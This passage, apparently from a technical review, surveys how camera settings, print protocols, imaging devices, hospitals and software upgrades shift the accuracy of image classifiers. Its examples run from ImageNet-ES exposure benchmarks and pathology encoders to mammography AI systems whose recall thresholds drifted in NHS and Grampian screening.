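3. It makes 64 versions of each by cropping and flipping, and keeps the 3% on which the model's prediction is least uncertain.
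4. Those versions vote on the label.

CLIP's accuracy under auto exposure was 49.0% on ImageNet-ES and 37.7% on ImageNet-ES-Diverse. Lens raised it to 82.5% and 61.1%, and MVP reached 87.9% and 67.3%. However, MVP starts from a version of CLIP with specially trained prompts, which scored 84.4% and 64.7% with Lens. Comparing the two methods on that version is fairer and puts MVP's advantage at about three points.

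Most of that advantage seems to come from the voting. When Im and colleagues skipped the second step and considered versions of all 27 photographs for the vote, accuracy was still 87.3% and 66.4%. Choosing the five closest photographs added less than a percentage point on either benchmark. With five settings chosen at random, accuracy on the printed pictures dropped to 61.9%, probably because five random settings often include few usable exposures.

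Changing the brightness and colour of a stored photograph did not work as well as taking another. When Im and colleagues added such changes to seven existing methods that adjust CLIP or its predictions during use, all seven became less accurate on ImageNet-ES's auto-exposure photographs.

### The same pictures under four new protocols

The large advantage of Lens and MVP over auto exposure comes from two benchmarks that overlapping groups made with the same camera. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, tested whether this advantage depends on the acquisition protocol. The protocol includes print size, distance, zoom and everything else about how researchers photographed a benchmark, apart from the factor under study.

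Yuan and colleagues picked 20 of the 1,000 ImageNet-ES-Diverse pictures at random, printed them on vinyl and photographed them in a dark room with a Sony a7R VI. They used five light levels, the same 27 manual settings and three auto-exposure shots per condition. They had to reconstruct how the digital pictures were turned into prints, because the published description of the original benchmark doesn't fully explain that step.

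The first protocol prints one pixel per dot at 600 dots per inch, so a picture 500 pixels wide is about 2 centimetres across, in the middle of a white page. The second zooms in on the same print. The third enlarges the print to 13 centimetres without zooming in, and the fourth enlarges the print and zooms in.

They tested the 12 network configurations from the Lens experiments. The table gives average accuracy in percent. Its bottom row uses the released ImageNet-ES-Diverse photographs of the same 20 pictures.

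| Protocol | Auto exposure | Lens | Best fixed setting | Best setting per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small print | 53.89 | 52.33 | 55.17 | 79.17 |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.94 | 59.50 | 60.50 | 81.33 |
| Large print | 86.31 | 85.08 | 86.67 | 94.67 |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.61 | 87.00 | 87.25 | 95.75 |
| Released photographs | 28.43 | 49.03 | 51.46 | 74.58 |

On the released photographs, Lens scored higher than auto exposure for every network, by 20.6 points on average. In all four new setups, it scored 0.6 to 1.6 points lower. Across the five protocols, auto-exposure accuracy on the same 20 pictures ranged from 28.43% to 87.61%, although no protocol was designed to make the task easier or harder.

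Print size affected accuracy more than zoom did. Enlarging the print raised auto-exposure accuracy by 32.4 points, while zooming in raised it by 7.1 points on the small print and 1.3 on the large one. When Yuan and colleagues zoomed in on the small print, the crop of one picture was 840 pixels wide, compared with 500 in the original, but accuracy in that setup was still 25 points lower than with the large print. The small print had probably already lost detail, because a printer mixes colours from patterns of dots and can't reproduce every shade in a single dot.

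### Why auto exposure did better

Lens's lead over auto exposure disappeared in the new setups because auto exposure did much better there. Auto exposure was 23 points below the best fixed setting on the released photographs but within 1.3 points of it in every new setup. Lens performed about the same in both studies relative to the best fixed setting, scoring 0.3 to 2.8 points below it in all five rows.

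Yuan and colleagues offer four possible reasons for the failure on the released photographs, none of which they tested:

- The printing or photographing lost more detail. The released crops look blurrier than the new ones.
- The camera measured the light over the wrong area. If a white page fills most of the frame, the camera may darken the whole photograph and underexpose the small picture in the middle.
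- The lighting was harder, although the published setup gives no clear sign of this.
- The two cameras choose exposures differently or process the photographs differently.

The white page alone can't easily explain the failure. With the small print and no zoom, a typical picture filled only about 0.3% of the frame, much the same as in the released benchmark, but the Sony's auto exposure still came close to the best fixed setting. The page could have caused the failure in combination with something else, such as a camera that measures light differently. The original uncropped photographs and their exposure data would help settle this, but they aren't public.

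The new study is small. Each network's result for Lens in a new setup comes from 100 cases, 20 pictures at five light levels each, and the five cases for one picture are likely to succeed or fail together. If the difference between Lens and auto exposure had a standard deviation of 20 points across pictures, the margin of error on the average difference would be about 9 points. The study therefore can't show that Lens is worse than auto exposure or rule out a modest advantage for Lens, but an advantage of 20 points in these setups is much harder to believe. The 20 pictures also seem fairly typical, since Lens's lead on their released photographs was not far below its lead on all 1,000.

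The results also differed between networks, which the averages don't show. With the large prints, Lens still beat auto exposure on all four ResNet and EfficientNet-B0 configurations, by 2 to 9 points. It did worse on most of the larger or more recent networks, which already did well under auto exposure.

### Four physical objects

Yuan and colleagues also photographed four scale models directly: a dog, two cars and a frog. They lit each one from the front, from behind and by weak reflected light, and tried 288 manual settings. Auto exposure gave an average accuracy of 62.5%, Lens 51.4% and the best fixed setting 54.9%. Here the fixed setting did worse than auto exposure, probably because one setting can't suit both a dim reflection and a strong backlight.

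Each network was tested on only 12 cases (four objects under three lights), so one case changes its score by 8.3 points. The larger number of settings may also have lowered Lens's score, because each extra exposure can produce a wrong prediction with high confidence, and one such photograph is enough to make Lens fail.

Choosing the best exposure for each case in hindsight gave 97.9%. Yuan and colleagues take this figure, and similar ones for the prints, as a sign that exposure control still has potential. But with 288 attempts per case, luck alone could explain much of this result. A network with an independent 1% chance of being right on each photograph would succeed at least once in 94% of cases. The task was also lenient, since any of 118 dog breeds and other dog classes counted as correct for the dog. The prints are better evidence because they had only 27 settings and 200 possible labels,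 but picking the best of many attempts inflates those figures too.

Baek, Han and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply. The CLIP results come from the same released photographs, so the large gains over auto exposure may depend on the same protocol. MVP's three-point lead over Lens is less vulnerable to this problem, because neither method uses the auto-exposure photographs.

### Fixing everything else in simulation

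*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models that control a robot arm from camera pictures and a written instruction. The tests run in simulation, so print size, room light and camera brand can't change by accident. Each test changes one of eleven properties of the robot's setup, in five steps of increasing severity, and keeps the tasks and starting positions fixed. A file written in advance specifies the exact change for every attempt, so other researchers can repeat it.

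Four of the properties concern the cameras. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for three of the nine models, averaged over the five steps.

| Model | No change | Main camera turned | Main camera moved | Field of view changed | Wrist camera shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.6 | 70.1 | 59.0 | 87.4 | 73.0 |
| OFT-Plus | 97.0 | 86.7 | 78.7 | 92.2 | 72.3 |
| X-VLA | 97.6 | 32.9 | 29.5 | 65.8 | 82.3 |

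Moving the main camera reduced success the most at the middle step, where the camera moves 20 degrees around the workspace and 20% closer or farther away. Success across the eight models with full results fell from 93.2% to 44.8%.

OFT-Plus has the same design as OpenVLA-OFT but was also trained on altered views from the main camera. It did much better than OpenVLA-OFT when that camera turned or moved, but no better when the wrist camera shifted. The ImageNet-ES experiment found the same limit, as training on synthetic damage helped with synthetic damage but not with real exposures.

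With a simulator, researchers can also check whether a picture still contains the necessary information. Cui and colleagues replayed a successful demonstration under each camera change and recorded which objects remained in view. In 5% of the attempts with a camera change, a required object never appeared, so failure in those attempts is little evidence about the model's ability. But OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 23% of attempts in one group of tasks with a moved camera, even though every required object was visible, so its failures there came from the unfamiliar view. ImageNet-ES has no equivalent check, so its average over all settings doesn't separate errors on usable photographs from errors on photographs that show almost nothing.

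At the middle step, the success rate across all models and changes was 76.7%, from 168,000 attempts. The attempts cover only 40 tasks, so the 95% interval is 74.2% to 78.9%, about twelve times as wide as it would be if the attempts were independent.

LIBERO-RIG doesn't vary exposure. Its results come from one simulated arm, so it is unknown whether moving a real camera would cause the same losses. *ImageNet-sES* (Kim, Baek and Kim, 2026) combines simulation with real photographs. It trains a network on a small set of ImageNet-ES photographs to make ordinary pictures look as if a camera had taken them under a given light and exposure. This takes much less work than photographing every picture again, but the network learns only from those photographs, so it probably reproduces the effects of the screen and the room as well as the exposure.

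## When the camera or site is tied to the label

A change of camera can cause errors even if both cameras record every object equally well. If one camera took most of the training pictures of a class, the network can learn to use that camera's noise or colours as evidence for the class. Researchers call such a clue a shortcut. It raises accuracy while camera and class are paired as they were in training, but causes errors when the pairing changes.

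### How an average can hide a shortcut

StoreFronts can't reveal a camera shortcut because all its training pictures came from one camera system, so the camera held no information about the type of shop. A network trained on pictures from several cameras can learn the shortcut, but a comparison between the cameras may still miss it.

In an invented example, a network learns to tell bakeries from pharmacies. A new camera took 90% of the bakery pictures in the training set, and an old camera took 90% of the pharmacy pictures. The table shows the network's error on each combination of shop and camera.

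| | New camera | Old camera |
|---|---|---|
| Bakeries | 5% | 35% |
| Pharmacies | 35% | 5% |

On a test set with equal numbers of the two types of shop, the error is 20% with either camera. The gap is zero because changing the camera raises the error on one type of shop by 30 points and lowers it on the other by the same amount.

Let q be the share of test pictures in which camera and shop are paired as they usually were in training. The total error is then 5q + 35(1 − q) percent. It is 8% with q = 0.9, as in the training data, 20% if camera and shop are unrelated (q = 0.5), and 32% if the usual pairing is reversed (q = 0.1). To find the shortcut, a researcher has to report the error for each combination of class and camera, or test on pictures with the pairing reversed.

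### Camera traces in image encoders

A classifier built on an encoder can use the camera as a clue only if the encoder's features contain a trace of it. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces in 47 encoders. Twenty-four were trained to match pictures with captions (as CLIP is), 11 were trained to predict ImageNet labels, and 12, including DINOv2, were trained on pictures alone.

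They left the encoders unchanged and trained a simple linear classifier on each one's features to predict how a picture had been made. They first processed ordinary pictures, for example by saving them at one of six JPEG settings. The caption-trained encoders did best, with accuracies above 80% for JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing on ImageNet pictures. Guessing would be right 17% of the time for the JPEG settings and 33% for the other two. The lowest JPEG quality was 75, so people would hardly notice some of these differences.

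To study cameras, Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with their EXIF tags. The photographs in this set, FlickrExif, date from January 2000 to August 2024, with no more than ten per user from any month.

People use different cameras for different subjects, so a classifier could guess the camera from the subject. A bird, for example, suggests a long lens. To prevent this, Ramos and colleagues covered the central 95% of each picture. If the cover had the same shape as the picture, it left a border about three pixels wide on a picture 224 pixels across, which was too little for the encoders to recognise objects. They also made sure that no photographer had pictures in both the training set and the test set.

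Even so, the classifier identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time with every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30% with some of them. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. The classifier never passed 30% with encoders trained on pictures alone. These results come from a revised version of the paper, in which all encoders receive the same visible border.

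The traces may not all come from the camera itself. Kodak cameras were common in the early 2000s and Apple phones only later, so the manufacturer is correlated with the period, and websites and editing programs changed over the same years. Accuracy was also higher when more of the picture was visible, which suggests that the subject carries some information about the camera.

In another test, which used whole pictures, Ramos and colleagues found the ten pictures with the most similar features to each one and counted how many came from the same kind of device (smartphone or other camera). The share was 70.0% for a large version of CLIP and 54.1% for DINOv2. If both kinds of device were equally common, an encoder with no trace of the device would score about 50%. People may photograph different things with phones, so CLIP's score may partly reflect what was photographed.

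### Five ways to process the training pictures

Ramos and colleagues then tested whether the traces change how a classifier labels the object. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the training pictures with features most similar to the test picture's and assigns their most common label. They ran five setups, which differed in how the training pictures were processed relative to the test picture.

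| Setup | Training pictures of the correct class | Training pictures of other classes |
|---|---|---|
| All-same | Same processing as the test picture | Same |
| All-diff | Different | Different |
| Pos-same | Same | Different |
| Neg-same | Different | Same |
| Uniform | Random | Random |

All-diff resembles a one-attribute split because all the training pictures differ from the test picture in the same way. Accuracy was usually only slightly lower than in the all-same setup, and the uniform setup gave similar results. But when processing was tied to the class, as in pos-same and neg-same, accuracy changed a lot for some encoders. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. Encoders trained with captions were the most sensitive, and those trained only on pictures were the least sensitive.

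A small calculation shows why all-diff can miss the problem. Suppose a difference in processing adds 0.10 to the distance between two pictures' features. When all the processing matches, a test picture of a dog is 0.30 from the nearest training dog and 0.35 from the nearest cat. In all-diff, both distances grow by 0.10, to 0.40 and 0.45, so the dog is still closer. In neg-same, the distance to the dog grows to 0.40 but the distance to the cat stays at 0.35, so the classifier gives the wrong answer. Real features don't add up this neatly, but the ranking can change for the same reason.

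The two tied setups are extreme because the processing depends on each test picture's correct class, so each test picture needs its own training set. Unlike a nearest-neighbour classifier, a classifier trained on many varied pictures might also learn to ignore the part of the features that records processing. Ramos and colleagues describe these setups as corner cases that could still arise in practice for a particular picture.

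### PairCams: finding the same scene again

For a test with real cameras, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They took both pictures from the same angle, with automatic exposure and no flash. The published list of devices contains 740 phone pictures and 720 camera pictures, so the older device in ten of the pairs was probably a 2013 Motorola phone.

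An encoder receives one picture of a scene and has to find the other picture of that scene in a collection. The rest of the collection are distractors, which show other scenes. In one version of the test, the distractors come from the same type of camera as the first picture, and in the other they come from the same type as the matching picture.

Every encoder did worse when the distractors shared the first picture's camera type, and the caption-trained encoders generally lost the most. A model that was almost perfect in the easier version could find the right picture less than 85% of the time in the harder one. The target picture is the same in both versions, so differences in framing or light between the two photographs of a scene can't easily explain the loss. The camera type must have made some pictures of different scenes more similar to each other than two pictures of the same scene.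 As in other comparisons between devices, the test doesn't show which part of the capture pipeline caused this.

### Training that weakens the traces

Encoders trained only on images are usually trained with heavy augmentation, while CLIP-like encoders mostly aren't. Ramos and colleagues suspected that this explains why CLIP keeps more traces. To check, they trained a small CLIP-like model with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur, both from scratch and starting from an existing model.

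These changes greatly reduced the traces of processing and their effect on object recognition. Traces of the camera and its settings also weakened, but less and not consistently. This may be because blurring or recolouring a picture is more like changing its processing than changing the lens and sensor. Training on altered pictures doesn't explain every difference between encoders. SigLIP, another model trained on captions, has weaker traces of JPEG compression than CLIP, although its training didn't use such heavy changes.

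### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

The association between processing and class, which the researchers created themselves in the encoder experiments, can arise unintentionally in hospital data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

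A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH pictures and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones. The metal markers that staff place in the corner to show left and right made the task easy, but they weren't necessary. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH picture were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% certainty.

Zech and colleagues then trained a network to detect pneumonia in pictures from both NIH and Mount Sinai. Its ranking score (AUC) was 0.931 on new pictures from the two hospitals together, but only 0.733 on NIH pictures alone, 0.805 on Mount Sinai pictures alone, and 0.815 on pictures from Indiana. A network can raise its score on the combined test by recognising which pictures came from Mount Sinai, because most of the pneumonia cases were there. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

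Hospitals also differ in patients and equipment, so Zech and colleagues ran an experiment to isolate the association between hospital and pneumonia. They made five sets of 20,000 patients. In every set, half the patients came from each hospital and 5% of all patients had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia at NIH (%) | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai (%) | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
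|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network did better at the training hospitals when the pneumonia cases were divided more unevenly between them. Its AUC there rose from 0.739 to 0.899, which is much more than the margins of error and strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a clue. The fall in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana pictures showed pneumonia and each AUC there has a margin of error of about 0.09. When both training hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals.

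All of Indiana's pictures come from one source, so the shortcut doesn't help a network tested on them. Zech and colleagues don't report a test with the association reversed, which would mean training on the last row's patients and testing on the first row's. A network that relied on the hospital would probably do much worse on that test.

A model trained and used within one hospital can also tie the device to the disease. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). Zech and colleagues later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the system stored the emergency department's images with black and white swapped.

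The labels may have strengthened the association in the original data. Mount Sinai's images counted as positive whenever a radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than at the other two sources.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) tests models on data that reverses the training association between a misleading feature and the label. In the test set, only 5% of the images with the misleading feature also had the condition the model was meant to detect. The share was much higher in training, up to 98%. The study compares several remedies, such as rebalancing the training data and penalising features that carry information about both the condition and the misleading feature. They generally helped little when the training association was moderate and more when it was strong. On chest X-rays, simple rebalancing was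 among the best methods.

### New hospitals and new camera traps

Two of the ten WILDS datasets that Koh and colleagues assembled also test models at new sites. One of them, Camelyon17-WILDS, contains 455,954 small pictures of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the model predicts whether the centre of each shows a tumour. The training pictures come from three hospitals and number 302,436, according to *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023). Researchers tune the model on pictures from a fourth hospital and test it on 85,054 from the fifth.

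Both classes are equally common in the training and test sets, so a change in class mix can't explain a drop in accuracy at the fifth hospital. But changing the hospital changes several attributes at once, including patients, staining and scanner. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that found staining was the main source of variation in similar data.

Using a test set from a single hospital also affects which remedies work. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) continues training a model on unlabelled test images, using the model's own predictions as labels. This improved results on Camelyon17-WILDS but not on FMoW-WILDS, whose satellite images come from many places and dates. The study suggests that the method works best when all the test images differ from the training images in the same way. The result is old, and the method has a risk: a model that has learned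 a wrong association could reinforce it by training on its own mistakes.

The other dataset, iWildCam2020-WILDS, has 203,029 photographs of 182 animal species, taken by 323 camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. The training set covers 243 traps and the final test set covers another 48. The recorded attribute is the camera, but a different camera here also means a different place, with its own background, plants, light and viewing angle. Two traps of the same model would still count as different cameras.

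The animals also differ from trap to trap. If one trap stands at a waterhole where zebras drink, a network can learn to label an image "zebra" whenever it shows that waterhole. At a new site this clue is missing, or misleading if another species drinks at a similar-looking waterhole. A drop in performance at new traps can come from the loss of such clues, unfamiliar views or a different mix of species, so it is little evidence about lenses or sensors. Koh and colleagues include many traps in the training set so that a model can learn what stays the same between sites. They score the model by macro F1, which gives rare species as much weight as common ones.

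### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Recent encoders for tissue slides learn from far more images than the X-ray networks of 2018, but their features still contain clear traces of the hospital each slide came from. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten of these encoders on 2,000 small images covering five cancer types and five medical centres. A simple classifier using the features of Phikon-v2 identified the centre 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time.

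De Jong and colleagues also introduced a measure called the robustness index. For every picture, they found the 50 with the most similar features and calculated

R = (number of neighbours with the same cancer type) / (number of neighbours from the same centre),

with both counts summed over all pictures. A low index means that the features group pictures by centre more than by disease. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. An encoder that placed these pictures at random would also score about 1, because the mix of cancer types in this collection is exactly as uneven as the mix of centres. The index is therefore useful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

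The classification errors are more direct evidence that the centre misleads a classifier. De Jong and colleagues looked at cases where a nearest-neighbour classifier confused two cancer types that all five centres had supplied. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of the neighbours responsible for the error should come from the same centre as the misclassified picture. With Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest of these neighbours did.

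*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) later introduced a larger benchmark, PathoROB, which covers 28 types of tissue and disease from 34 medical centres. All 20 encoders tested showed some weakness. According to BIFOLD, one of the research institutes behind the study, a classifier could identify the hospital an image came from with 88% to 98% accuracy using the encoders' features. In one case, a model confidently classified a clearly malignant image as normal because it came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue.

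*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which reviews an earlier version of the results, reports robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877 and a correlation of 0.69 between robustness and the amount of training data. It describes the best score as short of full robustness, so these scores are probably on a different scale from the one on which Virchow2 scored 1.2.

Kömen and colleagues found that larger encoders trained on more varied data, and those that had also learned from text, were the most robust. Ramos and colleagues, who used everyday photographs, found instead that encoders trained on captions had the strongest traces. These results may not conflict, because the encoders within each study also differ in size, training pictures and augmentation, so neither study isolates the effect of text. That effect may also depend on whether the captions or reports correlate with the camera or hospital.

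Most of these tests use small pieces of tissue, while a diagnosis depends on the whole slide. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) therefore varied the association between hospital and label for whole slides, using six encoders and four datasets. Hospital traces affected the final classification when hospital and label were correlated in training. The study covers only tasks with two classes and two hospitals, and controlling the association left fewer slides for training.

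It also tested ComBat, a statistical correction that removes differences between hospitals in the average and spread of each feature. ComBat gave no consistent improvement. One possible reason is that if most tumours come from one hospital, part of the difference between the hospitals' averages is the difference between tumour and healthy tissue. Removing it may take away information the classifier needs.

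Kömen and colleagues had more success with correcting stain colours and features, although some hospital-related errors remained. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, instead trained a small add-on to an encoder with strong augmentation. The resulting features showed fewer signs of which dataset a picture came from, much as Ramos and colleagues found with everyday photographs. This gives a classifier less to exploit, but only a test that pairs hospitals and labels differently from training can show whether it still uses the remaining signs.

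## What happened to systems in use

When a clinic uses an image classifier, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm. That threshold then has to work on next year's patients and machines. Observing a system in use tests the classifier and the threshold together, on images that nobody selected for a benchmark. But machines, software, patients and staff can all change within the same few months, so a change in performance seldom has one obvious cause.

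Breast screening suits this kind of observation because screening services repeat the same procedure on thousands of women and later learn which of them had cancer. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram (a breast X-ray) every three years. Two people read each mammogram. If they disagree, one or more others decide whether to recall the woman for more tests, a step called arbitration. The recall rate is the share of women that a reader or an AI system would call back. Most women who are called back turn out not to have cancer.

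### Google's system in the NHS

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues tested Google's mammography system in two stages in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026). The first stage used 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS services, mostly from 2015 and 2016. The researchers also counted cancers found up to 39 months after the mammogram. The system flagged 54.1% of all these cancers, and the first human reader flagged 43.7%. The system correctly cleared 94.3% of the women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the reader.

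In the second stage, the system ran at 12 sites of two London services between November 2023 and February 2024. It read the mammograms of 9,266 women, but its results did not affect their care. Kelly and colleagues had set a threshold for each service using mammograms from around 2016. After about two weeks, they found that the system was flagging far too many women for recall, so they raised the thresholds.

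| Recall rate (%) | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System, first threshold | 11.3 | 12.3 |
| First human reader, same period | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| System, adjusted threshold | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The aim was to keep the system within two points of the first reader. Service 1 barely met this target after the adjustment, but in service 2 the system was still 5.3 points above the reader.

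The system's ranking of cases seems to have stayed accurate. Its ranking score (AUC) was 0.98 in both stages when the researchers used the same short follow-up for each. However, the deployment included only 73 cancers, all found through routine screening. A cancer that only the system flagged would have counted as a false alarm, and a cancer that everyone missed would not have counted. The score makes a severe decline very unlikely, but a small one could have gone unnoticed.

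### Was the equipment the cause?

Kelly and colleagues report that between the two stages the services got newer machines, the human readers recalled fewer healthy women, and the mix of cases changed. They don't say how much each change contributed to the rise in recalls, but their figures rule out some of them as causes.

The readers' habits can't explain why the system recalled more women, because it made its decisions independently of the readers. A higher rate of cancer can't explain much either. Screening found cancer in only 0.79% of the women in the deployment, so doubling that rate would add less than one percentage point to recalls. More first-time visitors wouldn't be enough either, because in the older mammograms the system recalled 7.1% of women at their first screening and 6.5% of all women, both well below 11%.

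The main change must therefore have been in the pictures of healthy women. It could have come from new machines or from some trait of the women, such as denser breasts.

Direct evidence also links one machine to higher recall. In the older mammograms, the system recalled 10.9% of the 4,692 women photographed with a Hologic Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of the 77,840 photographed with its predecessor, the Lorad Selenia. These groups are too large for chance to be a plausible explanation for the difference. If a service had replaced every old machine with the new model, a difference of this size would account for most of the rise.

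That makes equipment the most likely main cause, but doesn't prove it, because the two machines were used on different women, possibly at different services, and each service had its own threshold. Settling the question would require mammograms of the same women on both machines, which would expose them to extra radiation.

### Threshold failure and ranking failure

An invented example shows how the recall rate can more than double while the AUC stays the same. A system gives 1,000 women a score between 0 and 1 and recalls everyone who scores at least 0.5. Ten of the women have cancer.

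| Score | Healthy women | Women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 790 | 1 |
| 0.4 to just under 0.5 | 130 | 1 |
| 0.5 to just under 0.6 | 50 | 2 |
| 0.6 or more | 20 | 6 |

The system recalls 70 healthy women and 8 with cancer, or 7.8% of the total. Then a software update makes the pictures sharper, and every score rises by 0.1. The system now recalls everyone who used to score at least 0.4, which is 200 healthy women and 9 with cancer, or 20.9%. The update doesn't change how the women rank, so the AUC stays the same. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 restores the original result exactly.

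Suppose instead that the update blurs a detail the system needs to recognise some tumours. Four of the eight cancers it used to find now score below 0.4, and all other scores stay the same. The system recalls 74 women, or 7.4%, which looks normal, but it misses six of the ten cancers. Lowering the threshold would help little, because to find eight cancers again the system would have to recall more than 200 healthy women.

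A service that monitors only the recall rate would notice the first failure within weeks but could miss the second for years. Kelly and colleagues had to base their adjustment on the recall rate because they didn't yet know which women had cancer.

Real systems show the first kind of failure too. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system for breast cancer* tested one system on mammograms from two manufacturers' machines. The AUC was 0.93 for one manufacturer and 0.92 for the other, but at the same threshold the system found 90.1% of the cancers on the first manufacturer's images and 81.8% on the second's. Some of this gap may be due to the patients, since each manufacturer's machines imaged a different group of women.

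*The silent trial* describes what looks more like a ranking failure in a model that detects obstructed kidneys in young children. Its performance fell sharply on new patients. These children were younger than those in the training data, more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side, and the image processing had changed. When the researchers gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney, its AUC improved only slightly. Those two differences therefore probably explain little of the drop, and the change in image processing is a more likely cause.

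### The Grampian software upgrade

The clearest case of a change in the capture pipeline comes from Grampian, in north-east Scotland. The breast screening service there paused all changes to its mammography machines while de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial system called Mia for *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. Earlier work at the same service had shown why this pause might be necessary.

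That work used mammograms from April 2016 to March 2019. The service had five Selenia Dimensions machines and upgraded the software on four of them on different dates. Mia didn't change, but its monthly recall rate rose from between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrades to between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards. The first human reader's rate stayed in much the same range, at 3.8% to 6.9% before and 2.5% to 7.9% after. The researchers traced the rise to the upgrades using the image file headers, which record the software version much as EXIF tags record a phone's settings.

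This is close to a one-attribute split on software version, since the hospital region, the machine model and the AI system all stayed the same. The different upgrade dates are especially helpful, because a change in the women or in the service would have had to reach each machine just as its software changed, which is hard to believe. The steady human recall rate also suggests that the women hadn't become harder to assess.

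It still falls short of a controlled experiment in some ways:

- Different women came before and after each upgrade, so the pictures weren't paired.
- The upgrade contained several changes to the images, and nobody tested which of them mattered.
- The fifth machine, which kept its old software, could have served as a control, but it was a mobile unit that screened few women.

None of these makes it likely that something other than the upgrade caused the jump. A service that kept the raw sensor data could run a paired test without taking extra X-rays, by processing the same data with both versions of the software.

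The remedy was a separate threshold for each software version, about 0.27 for the old and 0.43 for the new. With these thresholds, Mia recalled 13.0% of women in the test data and flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found by screening. The first reader recalled 5.4% and flagged 261. Mia still recalled many more healthy women than the reader did, but its scores remained useful.

*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found several versions of Hologic's software in use at the same time, so services can't assume that one upgrade will put all their machines on the same version. It also found other differences in settings that probably affect how the images look.

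### Correcting the scores without diagnoses

Setting a new threshold usually takes a lot of local data. For *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a companion to the NHS study, the developer used 10,000 past cases from each of two screening centres. Such data soon go out of date if the centre then upgrades its machines.

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, proposed a method that needs far fewer cases and no diagnoses. It assumes that the scores from the new machine should have the same distribution as those from the old one. Let F_old(s) be the share of old scores at or below s, and F_new(s) the same for the new machine. The method replaces each new score s with

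s′ = F_old⁻¹(F_new(s)).

For example, if 93% of the new machine's scores are at or below 0.62, and 93% of the old machine's scores were at or below 0.50, the correction changes a new score of 0.62 to 0.50. The old threshold can then stay the same. The correction never changes the order of the cases, so it doesn't change the AUC.

To imitate a software upgrade, Roschewitz and colleagues sharpened a set of mammograms from one scanner. This abruptly changed the balance between sensitivity (the share of cancers found) and specificity (the share of healthy cases cleared). The images were otherwise identical, so sharpening was certainly the cause, although a real upgrade may change other things as well. The correction method, which used scores from the previous two weeks at 250 women a week, soon restored the balance.

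They also tested a network on three makes of scanner it hadn't been trained for, and measured its performance with Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The correction raised the index from 0.295 to 0.651 on IMS Giotto scanners, but hardly changed it on Siemens (0.599 to 0.594) or GE scanners (0.644 to 0.640). On those two, it mainly exchanged one kind of error for the other to restore the intended balance. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to recall a healthy woman. As few as 250 cases from the new scanner were enough for the correction.

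The method gives wrong results if the scores change because the patients have changed. If a service starts to screen older women and more of them have cancer, their scores should rise, but the correction would lower them again. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend also monitoring changes in the patient population, and suggest waiting a few days before applying a correction so that people can look for other causes.

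The method can't repair a ranking failure either, and it could make one harder to notice. It matches the new scores to the old distribution, so the share of pictures above the threshold always returns to roughly its old value. In the earlier example with the blurred tumours, the recall rate would look normal before and after the correction.

### One threshold on three machines

Scores can differ widely between machines, and a Swiss screening programme provides a recent example. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial system, which gives each case a score of up to 100, on 22,673 mammograms from 2022 and 2023. They first chose the best single threshold for all the machines, 23, and then the best threshold for each machine.

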